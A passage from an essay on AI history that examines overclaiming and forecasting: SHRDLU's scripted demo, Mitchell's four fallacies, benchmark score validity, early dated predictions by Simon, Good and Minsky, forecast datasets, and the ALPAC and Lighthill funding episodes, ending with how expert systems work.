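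The small world made this possible. Winograd could write a separate subroutine for each verb because there were few things anyone could do to a block. He could store "red" as an entry beside an object's name, since the program never had to recognise a red block in poor light. If he had added a kitchen, with milk that goes off and a cat that might knock over the blocks, he would have needed many more facts and a way to tell which of them mattered.

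Students read the SHRDLU dialogue in textbooks for decades. In a 1991 oral history interview with the Charles Babbage Institute, Winograd said that he had worked through it very carefully, line by line. He said the program would probably answer a new question close in form and content to one in the dialogue, but that nobody had tried to make it good enough to hand to someone else. Haigh summarizes Winograd's view as that he had carefully scripted the dialogue and that the program was never robust enough to work reliably, even on its own table.

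The SHRDLU dialogue was scripted in the sense that Winograd chose the questions and improved the program until it could answer them, but the program did work out the replies itself. Other evidence about its reliability is thin and contradictory. *SHRDLU resurrection*, a page by enthusiasts who have tried to run the program again, reports one man's memory that it crashed "a lot" at MIT, but also quotes a written promise from 1973 of a reasonably fluent and debugged version.

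A printed dialogue leaves out the questions the program failed to answer. A reader who sees SHRDLU deal with the pyramids will naturally assume that it can manage simpler sentences. This is the same step from performance to competence that Brooks described, and researchers could make it as easily as students. Haigh quotes the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge as saying that researchers hoped SHRDLU's techniques would lead to more general programs for understanding language, but that "this hope was not realized". Winograd gave up AI research and went on to study how people use software.

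### Mitchell's four fallacies since 2021

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, brought these complaints together in 2021. She argued that four common assumptions still gave even experts a false sense of confidence about AI:

1. Narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence.
2. Things that are easy for people are easy for machines, and things that are hard for people are hard for machines.
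3. Words such as "read" and "learn" mean much the same for a machine as for a person.
4. Intelligence is all in the brain, so a machine can have it without a body.

Dreyfus would have recognised the belief in a continuum as his first-step fallacy. Mitchell's examples of supposed first steps include Deep Blue and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Deep Blue still supports her argument, since its methods led to little outside games, but GPT-3 does not. Developers enlarged models of the same kind and trained them further, and the resulting models can write software and solve advanced mathematical problems. GPT-3 was therefore a step towards much more general abilities than its own, though this doesn't prove that the same approach will lead to human-level AI. Hardly anyone could have distinguished the two cases at the time from the demonstrations alone.

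The assumption about easy and hard tasks is the one behind Moravec's paradox, but Mitchell's examples are now dated. She listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and chatbots now do it routinely. People seem to decide that a task was easy for machines once machines have done it. Mitchell counted translation among the tasks that had turned out relatively easy, though Dreyfus had thought it impossible for a digital computer.

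As an example of wishful mnemonics, Mitchell quotes an IBM executive who said that the company's program Watson could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds. She accepts that experts may use such words as shorthand, but she thinks the words can still influence how they see their own systems. She still values analogy, and *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, records her view that it is central to intelligence but goes wrong when people don't examine it closely. Her warning remains useful because companies now sell "reasoning" models that "think" before they answer. Experiments can show that the extra steps improve the answers, but calling those steps thinking adds nothing to that evidence.

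The assumption that intelligence does not need a body was the most disputed of the four, and Mitchell's case against it has weakened the most. She pointed to research suggesting that human thought depends heavily on the body and emotions, and she criticised the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton for expecting that larger hardware would let machines understand documents almost as humans do. Larger models without bodies have since come much closer to that understanding than her criticism would suggest. But they learned from writing by people with bodies, so they may have indirectly picked up some of what she thought a machine would lack.

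Mitchell also used the research on embodiment to argue against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips, which is similar to Yudkowsky's machine that makes tiny smiling faces. She doubted that a machine could be so intelligent without human common sense, because the two seem inseparable in people. But she is inferring what machines must be like from what people are like, a habit she criticises elsewhere in the paper.

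### What a benchmark score supports

Researchers name benchmarks as hopefully as they name procedures. Mitchell's examples are the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset and the General Language Understanding Evaluation. By 2021 the best programs had scored higher than people on both, which led to headlines claiming that computers understood language better than humans. But the tests covered only narrow versions of reading comprehension and language understanding, and programs could often do well by using shortcuts, which are patterns in the questions that give the right answer for the wrong reason.

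Suppose a program is tested on whether it can tell if one sentence follows from another. When it does, the second sentence often reuses words from the first, so a program that only counts shared words may get a high score. It will also output that "The man was bitten by the dog" implies "The man bit the dog". If the researchers had called their test G0034, reporters would have had to look at the questions to learn whether a score of 90% had anything to do with understanding.

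The set-up of a test can matter as much as its questions. For example, a benchmark might consist of small games whose rules the player has to discover by playing. A model plays them through a harness, the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves. The same model might win 60% of the games with the plain harness that the testers use for every company's models, and 95% with a harness that also keeps notes on the model's earlier moves.

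The lower score is the right one for comparing this model with other companies' models, because they all played under the same conditions. The higher score shows that the model can master nearly all of these games with suitable software around it, which is useful to a customer who has that software. With the plain harness, the model showed only some of what it could do, so someone who had seen only the 60% might have concluded that two-fifths of the games were beyond it.

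Grading errors can also hide a model's ability. OpenAI's audits in 2026 found many faulty tasks in two coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, which gives a model 500 problems from real software projects and runs tests on its repairs. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. A test might require an exact error message that the problem never mentions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

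The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked out the problems that models tended to fail, where faulty tests are most likely. About 82 problems had faulty tests, or 16% of the full set. In the worst case, a model that repaired every program correctly would score only about 84%. A weaker model that had been trained on the original repairs might score higher, because it could reproduce the exact wording needed to pass the tests.

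These two faults push scores in opposite directions, but they may not cancel out. A high score on SWE-bench Verified still shows that a model can produce many repairs that pass the tests, some perhaps from memory. A gap of a few points between two leading models is very weak evidence of which one writes better software. A model may also fail a problem because the test is faulty, which researchers can find out only by reading the model's repair.

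## What early AI researchers promised and how typical they were

Some of the researchers who overrated their programs also predicted when better ones would arrive. Histories of AI repeat about half a dozen of their forecasts from 1955 to 1970, usually quoting only a sentence of each. Muehlhauser (2016) looked up many of the originals for the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy and found that later writers often exaggerate the hype in them. Most of the forecasts were wrong even as originally stated.

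### A summer at Dartmouth

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a research proposal. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) suggested that ten men spend two months of 1956 studying how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves.

The four organisers of the Dartmouth summer project expected only "a significant advance" in "one or more of these problems", not a solution to intelligence in one summer. Their boldest statement, that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, was a conjecture with no date. They admitted that nobody had stated their idea about language precisely, and they called their idea about creativity "clearly incomplete".

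They were more confident about the hardware. They wrote that existing computers might be too slow and small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but that the main obstacle was that people did not know how to write programs that made full use of them. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 1*, note that the IBM 701, a computer of the time, had 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes. Anyone who expected such a machine to be intelligent had to assume that intelligence did not require most of the brain's activity.

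The deadline was the end of the summer. The workshop gave the field its name and started research on many of its topics, but it did not come close to solving any of the problems on the list. Armstrong and his co-authors call the predictions very wrong, which seems harsh for such a cautious text. But John McCarthy, one of the organisers, had apparently hoped for more than he put in writing. He recalled in 2006 that the workshop had not lived up to his expectations, mainly because AI was "harder than we thought".

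*AI prediction case study 1* also suggests why the organisers were hopeful. They had often turned messy problems into simple models that worked, and nobody had a good reason to think English would be harder for a computer than advanced arithmetic. But the everyday human terms in their models hid enormous complexity and created "an illusion of understanding". This is close to Yudkowsky's diagnosis, although Armstrong and his co-authors admit they are guessing at the organisers' reasons.

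### Simon's ten years

Herbert Simon made the most famous dated predictions in a speech at a banquet in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Simon and Newell (1958) published the text jointly as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts, in which Simon calls his claims "very strong assertions" and warns that there were still very few successful programs. His examples included programs for telling the letter O from the letter A, proving theorems, designing small electric motors and composing music. He then made four predictions for the next ten years.

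| Prediction for 1967 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem | Not by 1967. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, but people had supplied the conjecture |
| A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value | Not by 1967, though the answer depends on which critics one asks |
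| Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them | Did not happen, though psychologists did begin to use programs as models of thought |

Simon added that machines would be able to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". He gave no date, and Muehlhauser finds it unclear what he meant.

The speech supports Yudkowsky's claim better than the missed dates do, because Simon also said that he and his colleagues understood how thinking works. He said they had "the elements of a theory" of heuristic problem solving (solving problems by rules of thumb when no reliable procedure exists) and could use it to explain and imitate human thought.

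Simon had described three ways in which a problem can be hard for a computer. It may involve words instead of numbers, its goal may be vague, or there may be no practical procedure for solving it. An executive drafting a policy on sick leave faces all three. Theorem-proving and chess also lack a practical procedure, but their goals are clear. Simon's evidence came mostly from problems with clear goals, and he took it to show that computers would soon solve problems like the executive's too. He therefore overestimated both what his theory could explain and how fast programs would improve.

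### The perceptron in the newspapers

The next summer, newspapers reported on the perceptron, an early neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was developing at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory with US Navy funding. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes a New York Times headline calling it an "Embryo of Computer Designed to Read and Grow Wiser". The article also quotes Rosenblatt's claim that brains could be built that would reproduce themselves on an assembly line and be conscious of their existence. Smithsonian's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* quotes another Times headline, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", from 13 July 1958.

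Rosenblatt (1958) explained the machine himself that summer in his laboratory's magazine. In its simplest form, it learned to tell squares from circles as follows:

1. A grid of light-sensitive points sent signals through random connections to two sets of units.
2. The first set pushed the machine towards answering "square" and the second towards "circle". The stronger total signal won.
3. During training, the experimenter showed the machine a shape and forced the right answer. The active units in the winning set then grew stronger.
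4. A new square tended to activate many of the same units as earlier squares, so the first set usually won.

Rosenblatt calculated that with 100 units in each set and 100 examples of each shape, the machine would classify a new shape correctly 85% of the time. But without an experimenter to force the answers during training, this version ended up giving the same answer to everything.

Rosenblatt had recently proved that a modified perceptron, in which the strength of the units faded over time, would sort what it saw into meaningful classes with no human help. He was simulating this version on a computer but had not yet built it. Yet his article began by announcing that the world was about to witness the birth of a machine that could recognise its surroundings without human training. The Office of Naval Research, which funded the work, went further that July in its Digital Computer Newsletter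 (1958), stating that Rosenblatt had "successfully demonstrated and proven" the concept. Some of the exaggeration therefore came from Rosenblatt and his sponsor, not only from reporters.

The end of the article was much more cautious. Rosenblatt imagined perceptrons that would translate speech, summarise scientific papers and explore other planets, but wrote that nobody could yet evaluate "such speculation". He did not expect practical uses "in the immediate future", and thought the next stage might take two to ten years. His only firm deadline was for a working model within a year. His laboratory built the Mark I, a machine with 400 light sensors that learned to recognise simple patterns. Much larger neural networks now translate speech and summarise papers, so Rosenblatt's speculations have held up better than Simon's predictions, which had specific deadlines.

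### "Any work that a man can do"

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser found that the sentence comes from a passage about which jobs people would still have in 1980. Simon expected people to keep an advantage in driving earth-moving equipment, manual work on rough ground, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on meeting face to face.

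Simon was using the economists' idea of comparative advantage, which resolves the apparent contradiction. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 invoices or dig two metres of trench, while a man can process five invoices or dig one metre. The machine is better at both jobs. But in the time it takes to dig a metre, the machine could have processed 50 invoices, and the man only five. An employer with a limited number of machines should therefore use them for the invoices and have the man dig.

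Muehlhauser takes the passage as a reason to doubt that Simon was predicting human-level AI. The passage does show that Simon was not predicting an end to human work, although the sentence by itself suggests that he was. But the invoice example works even though the machine is better at everything, so the jobs Simon left to people don't weaken his claim about what machines would be able to do. He repeated that claim elsewhere in the same year. Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, quotes him as saying that in "much less than 25 years" it would be technically possible to replace people with machines in every function of an organisation. Simon also expected that within ten years machines would match the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information.

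His deadlines were therefore 1970, 1980 and well before 1985, and he missed all of them. His guess about jobs was better. He expected the workforce to contain relatively more mahouts (elephant drivers) and wheelbarrow pushers and fewer scientists and executives. Machines did have great trouble with rough ground and unfamiliar objects, as Moravec later stressed, but executives did not become scarce.

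### Good's dates and Minsky's generation

The British mathematician and codebreaker I. J. Good forecast advanced AI at least four times. He often gave a range, so his predictions are easier to check than most.

| Year of forecast | What Good expected | When he expected it |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" | In 13 to 30 years, so between about 1972 and 1989 |
| 1962 | Machines that could take over the hardest problems in science | 1978 |
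| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity | More likely than not before the end of the century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

None of these machines arrived on time, even by 2004, the latest date in his 1970 range. In the eight years from 1962 to 1970, his central date moved 16 years later. His 1959 estimate did allow for failure, since it applied only if the machine came within a century, which he thought more likely than not.

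Good argued in 1962 that the main problem was probably to build a machine with the potential intelligence of a small lizard, which cannot play draughts. He thus avoided the mistake of treating chess as the hard part of intelligence. He thought a machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, and one with the potential of the infant Isaac Newton only slightly more than that. He was probably right that a lizard's abilities are harder to build than they look. But he had no experience of building even a lizard-level machine, so he had little basis for his date of 1978 or his cost estimate of about half a billion dollars.

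In 1961 Marvin Minsky said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his listeners' lifetime. He was more definite in a 1967 book. He wrote that he was "convinced" that within a generation machines would be able to do nearly everything the intellect does, and that "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. By then computers played superb chess, but no machine could hold an ordinary conversation or follow the plot of a film.

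### The quotation in Life

Minsky probably did not make the most extreme forecast attributed to him. In November 1970 Life magazine published "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person", Brad Darrach's article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. According to Darrach, Minsky told him that within three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell jokes, and would educate itself to genius level within months.

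Muehlhauser collected reasons to distrust the article. Minsky denied the statement as soon as he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he said Darrach had made the quotation up. The researcher Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach described the robot hurrying from office to office, but Raphael said his team had been changing computers during the visit and never demonstrated anything.

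Some of Darrach's errors can be confirmed without a witness. He misspelled the robot Shakey's name as "Shaky" and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also claimed that, with the right equipment, the robot could travel around the moon for months without instructions, collecting rocks and laying bridges over crevices, but according to the historian Daniel Crevier, it could barely get down a straight corridor.

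Minsky had an obvious reason to deny a forecast that made him look foolish, but he denied it before anyone could know it would fail. His later account of his views is less reliable. He recalled agreeing with McCarthy that an intelligent system might take between four and 400 years, but Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky saying this before 1981. The safest conclusion is that Minsky was very optimistic, as his 1967 book shows, but that there is no good evidence he expected success by 1978.

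### What 67 computer scientists expected

Two years after the Life article, researchers asked 67 British and American computer scientists "working in, or close to" machine intelligence when they expected computers with the intelligence of a human adult. Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, reported the survey in 1973. Muehlhauser gives the results:

| Expected wait from 1972 | Share of respondents |
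|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. About three-quarters of the respondents did not expect success by 1992, so the timetable that Darrach attributed to Minsky was far from typical. Simon's 1960 forecasts were also far from typical by the standards of 1972. But Good's date of 1994 would have put him in the middle group. Minsky's "generation" fell around the border between the first two groups, so it was optimistic but not eccentric.

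The respondents as a group were not especially cautious either. More than half expected machines to reach adult human intelligence within 50 years, or by 2022. In 2022, no machine could do the full range of intellectual work that an adult does.

The survey came too late to show what most researchers thought when Simon spoke in 1957. By 1972, the ten years Simon had given his predictions had passed, an official American report had found in 1966 that useful machine translation was not in sight, and Dreyfus had published his attack. Some of the 42% may have been more hopeful in the 1950s. The survey also apparently did not measure respondents' confidence, so near-certain answers and guesses count equally. Muehlhauser knows of no other survey of this kind before 2005.

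There are only scattered remarks from the earlier years, and some are sceptical. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had signed the Dartmouth proposal, but by 1961 he thought that tasks such as translation and pattern recognition might need a new kind of computer. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". McCarthy and Minsky argued for more optimism at a public discussion in 1961. Minsky was willing to bet that an IBM 704 with the right program could read print faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no computer expert, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

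### Ninety-five predictions and one misread column

Later researchers tried to study forecasts in bulk instead of relying on famous quotations. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used 257 predictions about AI from the 1950s onwards, 95 of which included an estimate of when human-level AI would arrive. The Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, had collected the predictions.

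The forecasters worded their predictions in many different ways, so Stuart Armstrong turned each one into a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he used the middle; if they gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. He also treated dates for machines slightly below or far above human level as dates for human-level AI. The resulting dates often differed by 50 years or more.

Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular jokes about such forecasts. The first is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The pair rejected this because only 12 of the 55 forecasts they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second is that AI is always about 20 years away. They found weak support for this, as 21 of 62 expert forecasts (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert forecasts (39%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. The 15 forecasts that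 had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing to predictions of dates.

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet recorded how each person had reached the forecast, with entries such as "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority", but not who was an expert. There were 62 forecasts labelled "expert authority", the same as the number of Armstrong and Sotala's supposed experts, and the remaining 33 matched the number of their non-experts.

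The "expert" label meant that a forecast rested on an expert's opinion without further reasons. An AI researcher who extrapolated from computer speeds was therefore counted as a non-expert, while Darrach, a journalist, was counted as an expert. Good, Moravec, Rodney Brooks and two others appeared in both groups because they had sometimes given reasons and sometimes not. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error.

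Grace published Armstrong's new breakdown of people by occupation. It separates researchers working toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with abilities as broad as a person's, from other AI researchers.

| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
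| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

So the groups seem to differ, and the more relevant division is between people who work towards AGI and other researchers. One likely reason is that people who think human-level AI is close are more willing to spend a career on it. Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse", but he still saw a tendency in every group except "others" to choose dates 10 to 25 years ahead.

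Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, reached a similar result after cleaning the collection. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates, survey results and some entries that were not about general AI, and added a few missing forecasts, which left 65. Among forecasts made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for 13 AGI researchers, 2051 for 16 other AI researchers, 2030 for six futurists and 2101 for six others. Groups of six are far too small for the exact years to be reliable.

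This correction removes a reason for thinking that experts predict dates no better than anyone else, but it does not show that they predict them well. Nearly all the forecasts in the collection were for years that had not yet come, so nobody could check their accuracy.

AI Impacts found that all six forecasts from before 1980 predicted that AI would arrive in less than 30 years, the median for the whole collection. If each forecast had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would do so is about 1.6%. The early forecasters therefore look unusually optimistic, but this calculation assumes that their forecasts were independent. They knew one another's work, and Minsky told an audience in 1961 that he thought Simon and his colleagues shared his view.

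The 65 forecasts also do not represent the field. Muehlhauser counted only five from the first AI scientists. Another 18 came from a close group of futurists, including Yudkowsky, who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 came from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The vast majority of early AI publications gave no timetable, so they supplied no forecasts to collect.

### Why the boldest promises were the ones people heard

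People who volunteer a forecast may predict earlier dates than colleagues who forecast only when asked. AI Impacts tested this by comparing public statements with seven surveys or sets of interviews of roughly similar people. In three cases the survey's median date was later than that of the public statements, by 7, 11 and 23 years. In one it was two years earlier, and in the other three it fell within the range of the public statements. AI Impacts estimates the overall difference at about a decade.

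The matching was rough, and one set of interviews appears in both of the groups compared. Nearly all the forecasts were made much later than Simon's. Still, the same thing could easily have happened in 1957, because a researcher who expected human-level AI to take 80 years had nothing exciting to announce.

Reporters could then choose among those who did speak. Darrach wrote that other researchers called Minsky's timetable wishful and said they would need 15 years, and that many computer scientists dismissed such talk as "cybernetic hoopla". But later writers mostly repeated the forecast of three to eight years attributed to Minsky. Armstrong and Sotala opened their paper by citing Darrach for the view that AI was just around the corner. Minsky had for decades denied making that forecast, but it became an example of what people in the field used to believe.

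Researchers also had a financial reason to make bold promises. Haigh points out that their laboratories depended on keeping a few rich sponsors hopeful. In the 1960s the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) reportedly provided over half of the world's spending on AI, and most of that money went to MIT and Stanford. Patrick Winston, the director of MIT's AI laboratory, told Fortune magazine in 1982 that when money was scarce, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

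Winston's remark is the best evidence that researchers promised more than they believed, but it does not explain every forecast. Good had no AI laboratory to fund, yet his dates were about as early as Minsky's. Simon made his four predictions to operations researchers at a dinner. Minsky and McCarthy argued for optimism against Pierce, who was not offering them funding and did not change his mind.

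ARPA's funding practices also weaken the argument that researchers overpromised to win money. Haigh describes how the agency funded well-connected groups without holding formal competitions or asking for specific results. J. C. R. Licklider, who first ran its computing programme, gave MIT generous funding without being sure that human-level AI was close. In 1960, before he took the job, he had written that people and computers would work as partners for some time before machines could do without people. He guessed that this period would last 15 years, but added that it might be 10 or 500.

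## What failed promises did to the field's funding and reputation

Many histories of AI say that sponsors eventually punished the field for its failed promises. They usually describe two AI winters, periods when funding and interest fell after disappointment, from about 1974 to 1980 and from about 1987 to 1993. This account leaves out an earlier collapse, in machine translation, which fits that story of punishment better than anything that happened in the 1970s.

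### Machine translation loses its sponsors

In October 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice on machine translation, on behalf of his own agency, the Defense Department and the CIA. The three agencies had funded this work for about a decade. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce, the Bell Labs director who had asked Minsky in 1961 how long he would have to wait.

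ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as producing a useful text in another language with no human translating or editing. By that standard, the committee wrote, there had been no machine translation of general scientific text, and "none is in immediate prospect". After eight years of work, a team at Georgetown University still needed people to correct its machine output. The corrected translations took slightly longer to produce than ordinary human ones and cost more.

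The committee printed four programs' translations of a Russian article on space biology. One program translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets", which is roughly what the words mean separately. Another translated "cells of various tissues" as "cages of different fabrics". In a test using physics texts, people who read uncorrected machine translations were 21% slower than people who read human ones, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

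The committee compared these samples with some sentences from the January 1954 Georgetown-IBM demonstration. The 1954 sentences, such as "TNT is produced from coal", were easier to read. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers this comparison a major flaw, because the 1954 program could handle only a restricted set of sentences, while the later programs faced text that nobody had prepared for them. The comparison was unfair to the later programs, but it does show how the demonstration could have misled a sponsor. ALPAC called such early results "deceptively encouraging".

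Besides criticizing the quality of machine translation, the committee argued that human translators were plentiful and cheap. The employment service in Washington had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator. The Air Force was paying $36 per 1,000 Russian words for corrected machine translations, while a government agency charged $16 per 1,000 English words for human translations that experts judged better. The committee wrote that it might have taken a different view if there had been a pressing need.

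According to Hutchins, the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for about twenty years, and an interest in the subject became "almost shameful". But some projects had ended before the report, at Washington and Michigan in 1962 and at Harvard in 1964, and Georgetown had received no money after 1963. Projects at Wayne State University and Texas continued until 1972 and 1975 respectively. Hutchins also thinks the government spent closer to $12–13 million over ten years than the $20 million ALPAC reported, since ALPAC's total included computer equipment and the committee's own $59,000 cost.

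ALPAC still recommended supporting computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science. Pierce suggested $2.5–3 million a year for this, more than the government had been spending each year on machine translation, even by ALPAC's own figure. He explained that small experiments with miniature models of language had been "seriously deceptive", so researchers needed to work on a larger scale.

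Machine translation is the strongest example of the usual story, in which failed promises led to funding cuts. Its sponsors wanted a particular product, could compare it with human translation, and stopped paying when it was worse and more expensive.

### Lighthill's 39 days

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an independent opinion. Lighthill had not worked in AI and said he would describe how the field looked to a lay person after two months of reading and asking questions. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) reports finding a claim for payment among Lighthill's papers, for 39 whole days of work at £12.60 a day.

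The council published his survey in 1973, with comments by four other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He divided AI into three categories:

| Category | Aim | Examples | Lighthill's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: advanced automation | To replace people at particular tasks | Reading print, recognising speech, proving theorems | Clear aim, some respectable progress, frequent disappointments |
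| B: building robots | To form a bridge between A and C by imitating human abilities | General-purpose robots, SHRDLU | Even more disappointing, with no clear reason for doing it |
| C: computer-based study of the nervous system | To explain how brains and minds work | Models of vision and memory | Clear aim, some respectable progress |

Lighthill's argument depended on category B, the bridge between advanced automation and models of the brain. If the bridge was not worth building, automation belonged with engineering and computer science, and the brain models belonged with biology and psychology. The council would then have no single field called AI to support. Lighthill praised SHRDLU, a program that moved blocks on a simulated table, but added that "One swallow does not make a summer".

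Lighthill's criticism drew partly on broken promises. He wrote that the field's expectations had often been disappointed, and he blamed the failures in theorem-proving on the explosive growth in the number of combinations a program had to check. But Agar's research suggests other reasons for his verdict. Throughout his career, Lighthill believed that the best research stayed close to practical problems, so he would have objected to a robot that imitated people without doing a useful job even if nobody had exaggerated its prospects.

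The council had also given him what Agar calls a preliminary steer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls it quite a strong one and mentions the council's concern about costs. Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, writes that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. Michie's group was the country's most important in AI, and Edinburgh had been pressing for an American computer. Agar also cites the sociologist James Fleck, who found that AI researchers' publicity and freedom from teaching had annoyed departments with heavy teaching loads.

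Michie complained for years that Lighthill had been unqualified and too hasty. But in a report to the council in the mid-1960s, Michie himself had divided the field in nearly the same way, with a question mark on the part Lighthill called the "bridge".

The report's effects are harder to establish than its origins. According to a later overview, published with an archived copy of the *Lighthill Report*, British academics and funders had a "massive loss of confidence" in AI that lasted almost a decade, although research continued. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government ended support for AI in all but two universities. Lighthill claimed in a 1982 letter that his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" while Michie moved to the sidelines. He was defending his own work, but Edinburgh could have done well in the end even if British AI as a whole had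 shrunk.

### The dispute about the 1970s

Some accounts say that Lighthill's report also frightened American sponsors. Haigh finds it unclear how, or even whether, an attack on one controversial British laboratory could have done this. In a law that Haigh dates to 1973, Congress barred ARPA, American researchers' main sponsor at the Pentagon, from funding research not directly related to military needs. The agency added "Defense" to its name, becoming DARPA, and attached more conditions to its funding.

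Concern that the military had too much power over university research had grown during the Vietnam War, and Congress acted in response. Lawmakers would probably have passed the measure even if AI researchers had kept every promise. But a laboratory with a working product might have found it easier to show a military use, so the failures may have worsened the law's effect on AI research.

Haigh argues that there was no AI winter in the 1970s. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an American society of computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. By 1978, one in eleven ACM members belonged to SIGART. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became more common in books during the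 supposed winter.

These figures measure interest in AI, but an AI winter also involves a loss of funding. Programmers could join SIGART for its newsletter even if a laboratory couldn't get the grant it needed to buy a computer. Haigh accepts that the elite laboratories probably felt the cuts most. For example, when ARPA's money for the robot project at the Stanford Research Institute ran out, Peter Hart, one of the project's researchers, moved to other work. Haigh thinks that people at these laboratories gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs, so their bad years came to be remembered as bad for the whole field.

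Even insiders disagree about how the field fared in the 1970s. Danny Hillis, who visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974, remembered it as in "explosive growth", but when he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder. Nils Nilsson, who worked at the Stanford Research Institute, dated AI's "boomtimes" from about 1975. He wrote that the promise of important applications had sustained overall funding despite the new law and Lighthill's report.

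Britain and a few famous American laboratories seem to have had an AI winter while the rest of the field grew. Broken promises contributed to the British funding cuts, but there is only weak evidence that they caused the American ones.

### How an expert system works

The applications Nilsson had in mind were mainly expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. Their best-known advocate was Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor and former student of Herbert Simon. One of his group's systems, Mycin, diagnosed blood infections.

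Specialists seldom have their knowledge ready as a list of rules, so a "knowledge engineer" had to get it out of them. Haigh describes the procedure in Communications of the ACM. The engineer interviewed the specialist, drafted some rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the specialist what to change. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough for a program to match a highly skilled professional.

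Here is an invented rule for a program that checks customers' orders for computers:

```
IF    a disk drive in the order has no slot
AND   every slot in the main cabinet is full
AND   the order has no second cabinet
THEN  add a second cabinet to the order
```

The program starts with a list of facts about the order. A separate part, the inference engine, looks for a rule whose conditions all match the facts, carries it out and looks again. Suppose a customer orders four disk drives and a cabinet with three slots. Other rules put three drives in the slots. The rule above then applies to the fourth drive and adds a second cabinet. This new fact may trigger another rule, which adds a power cable for the new cabinet. When no more rules apply, the program prints the list of parts. If an engineer asks why the cable is there, the program can list the rules that led to it.

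XCON, the most celebrated expert system, did this kind of work. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not Drew McDermott, who criticised wishful mnemonics) designed it for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer. The first version used 480 rules to turn a customer's requirements into instructions for the factory. According to the textbooks and magazines of the time, it replaced a lengthy review and cut months from delivery times. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

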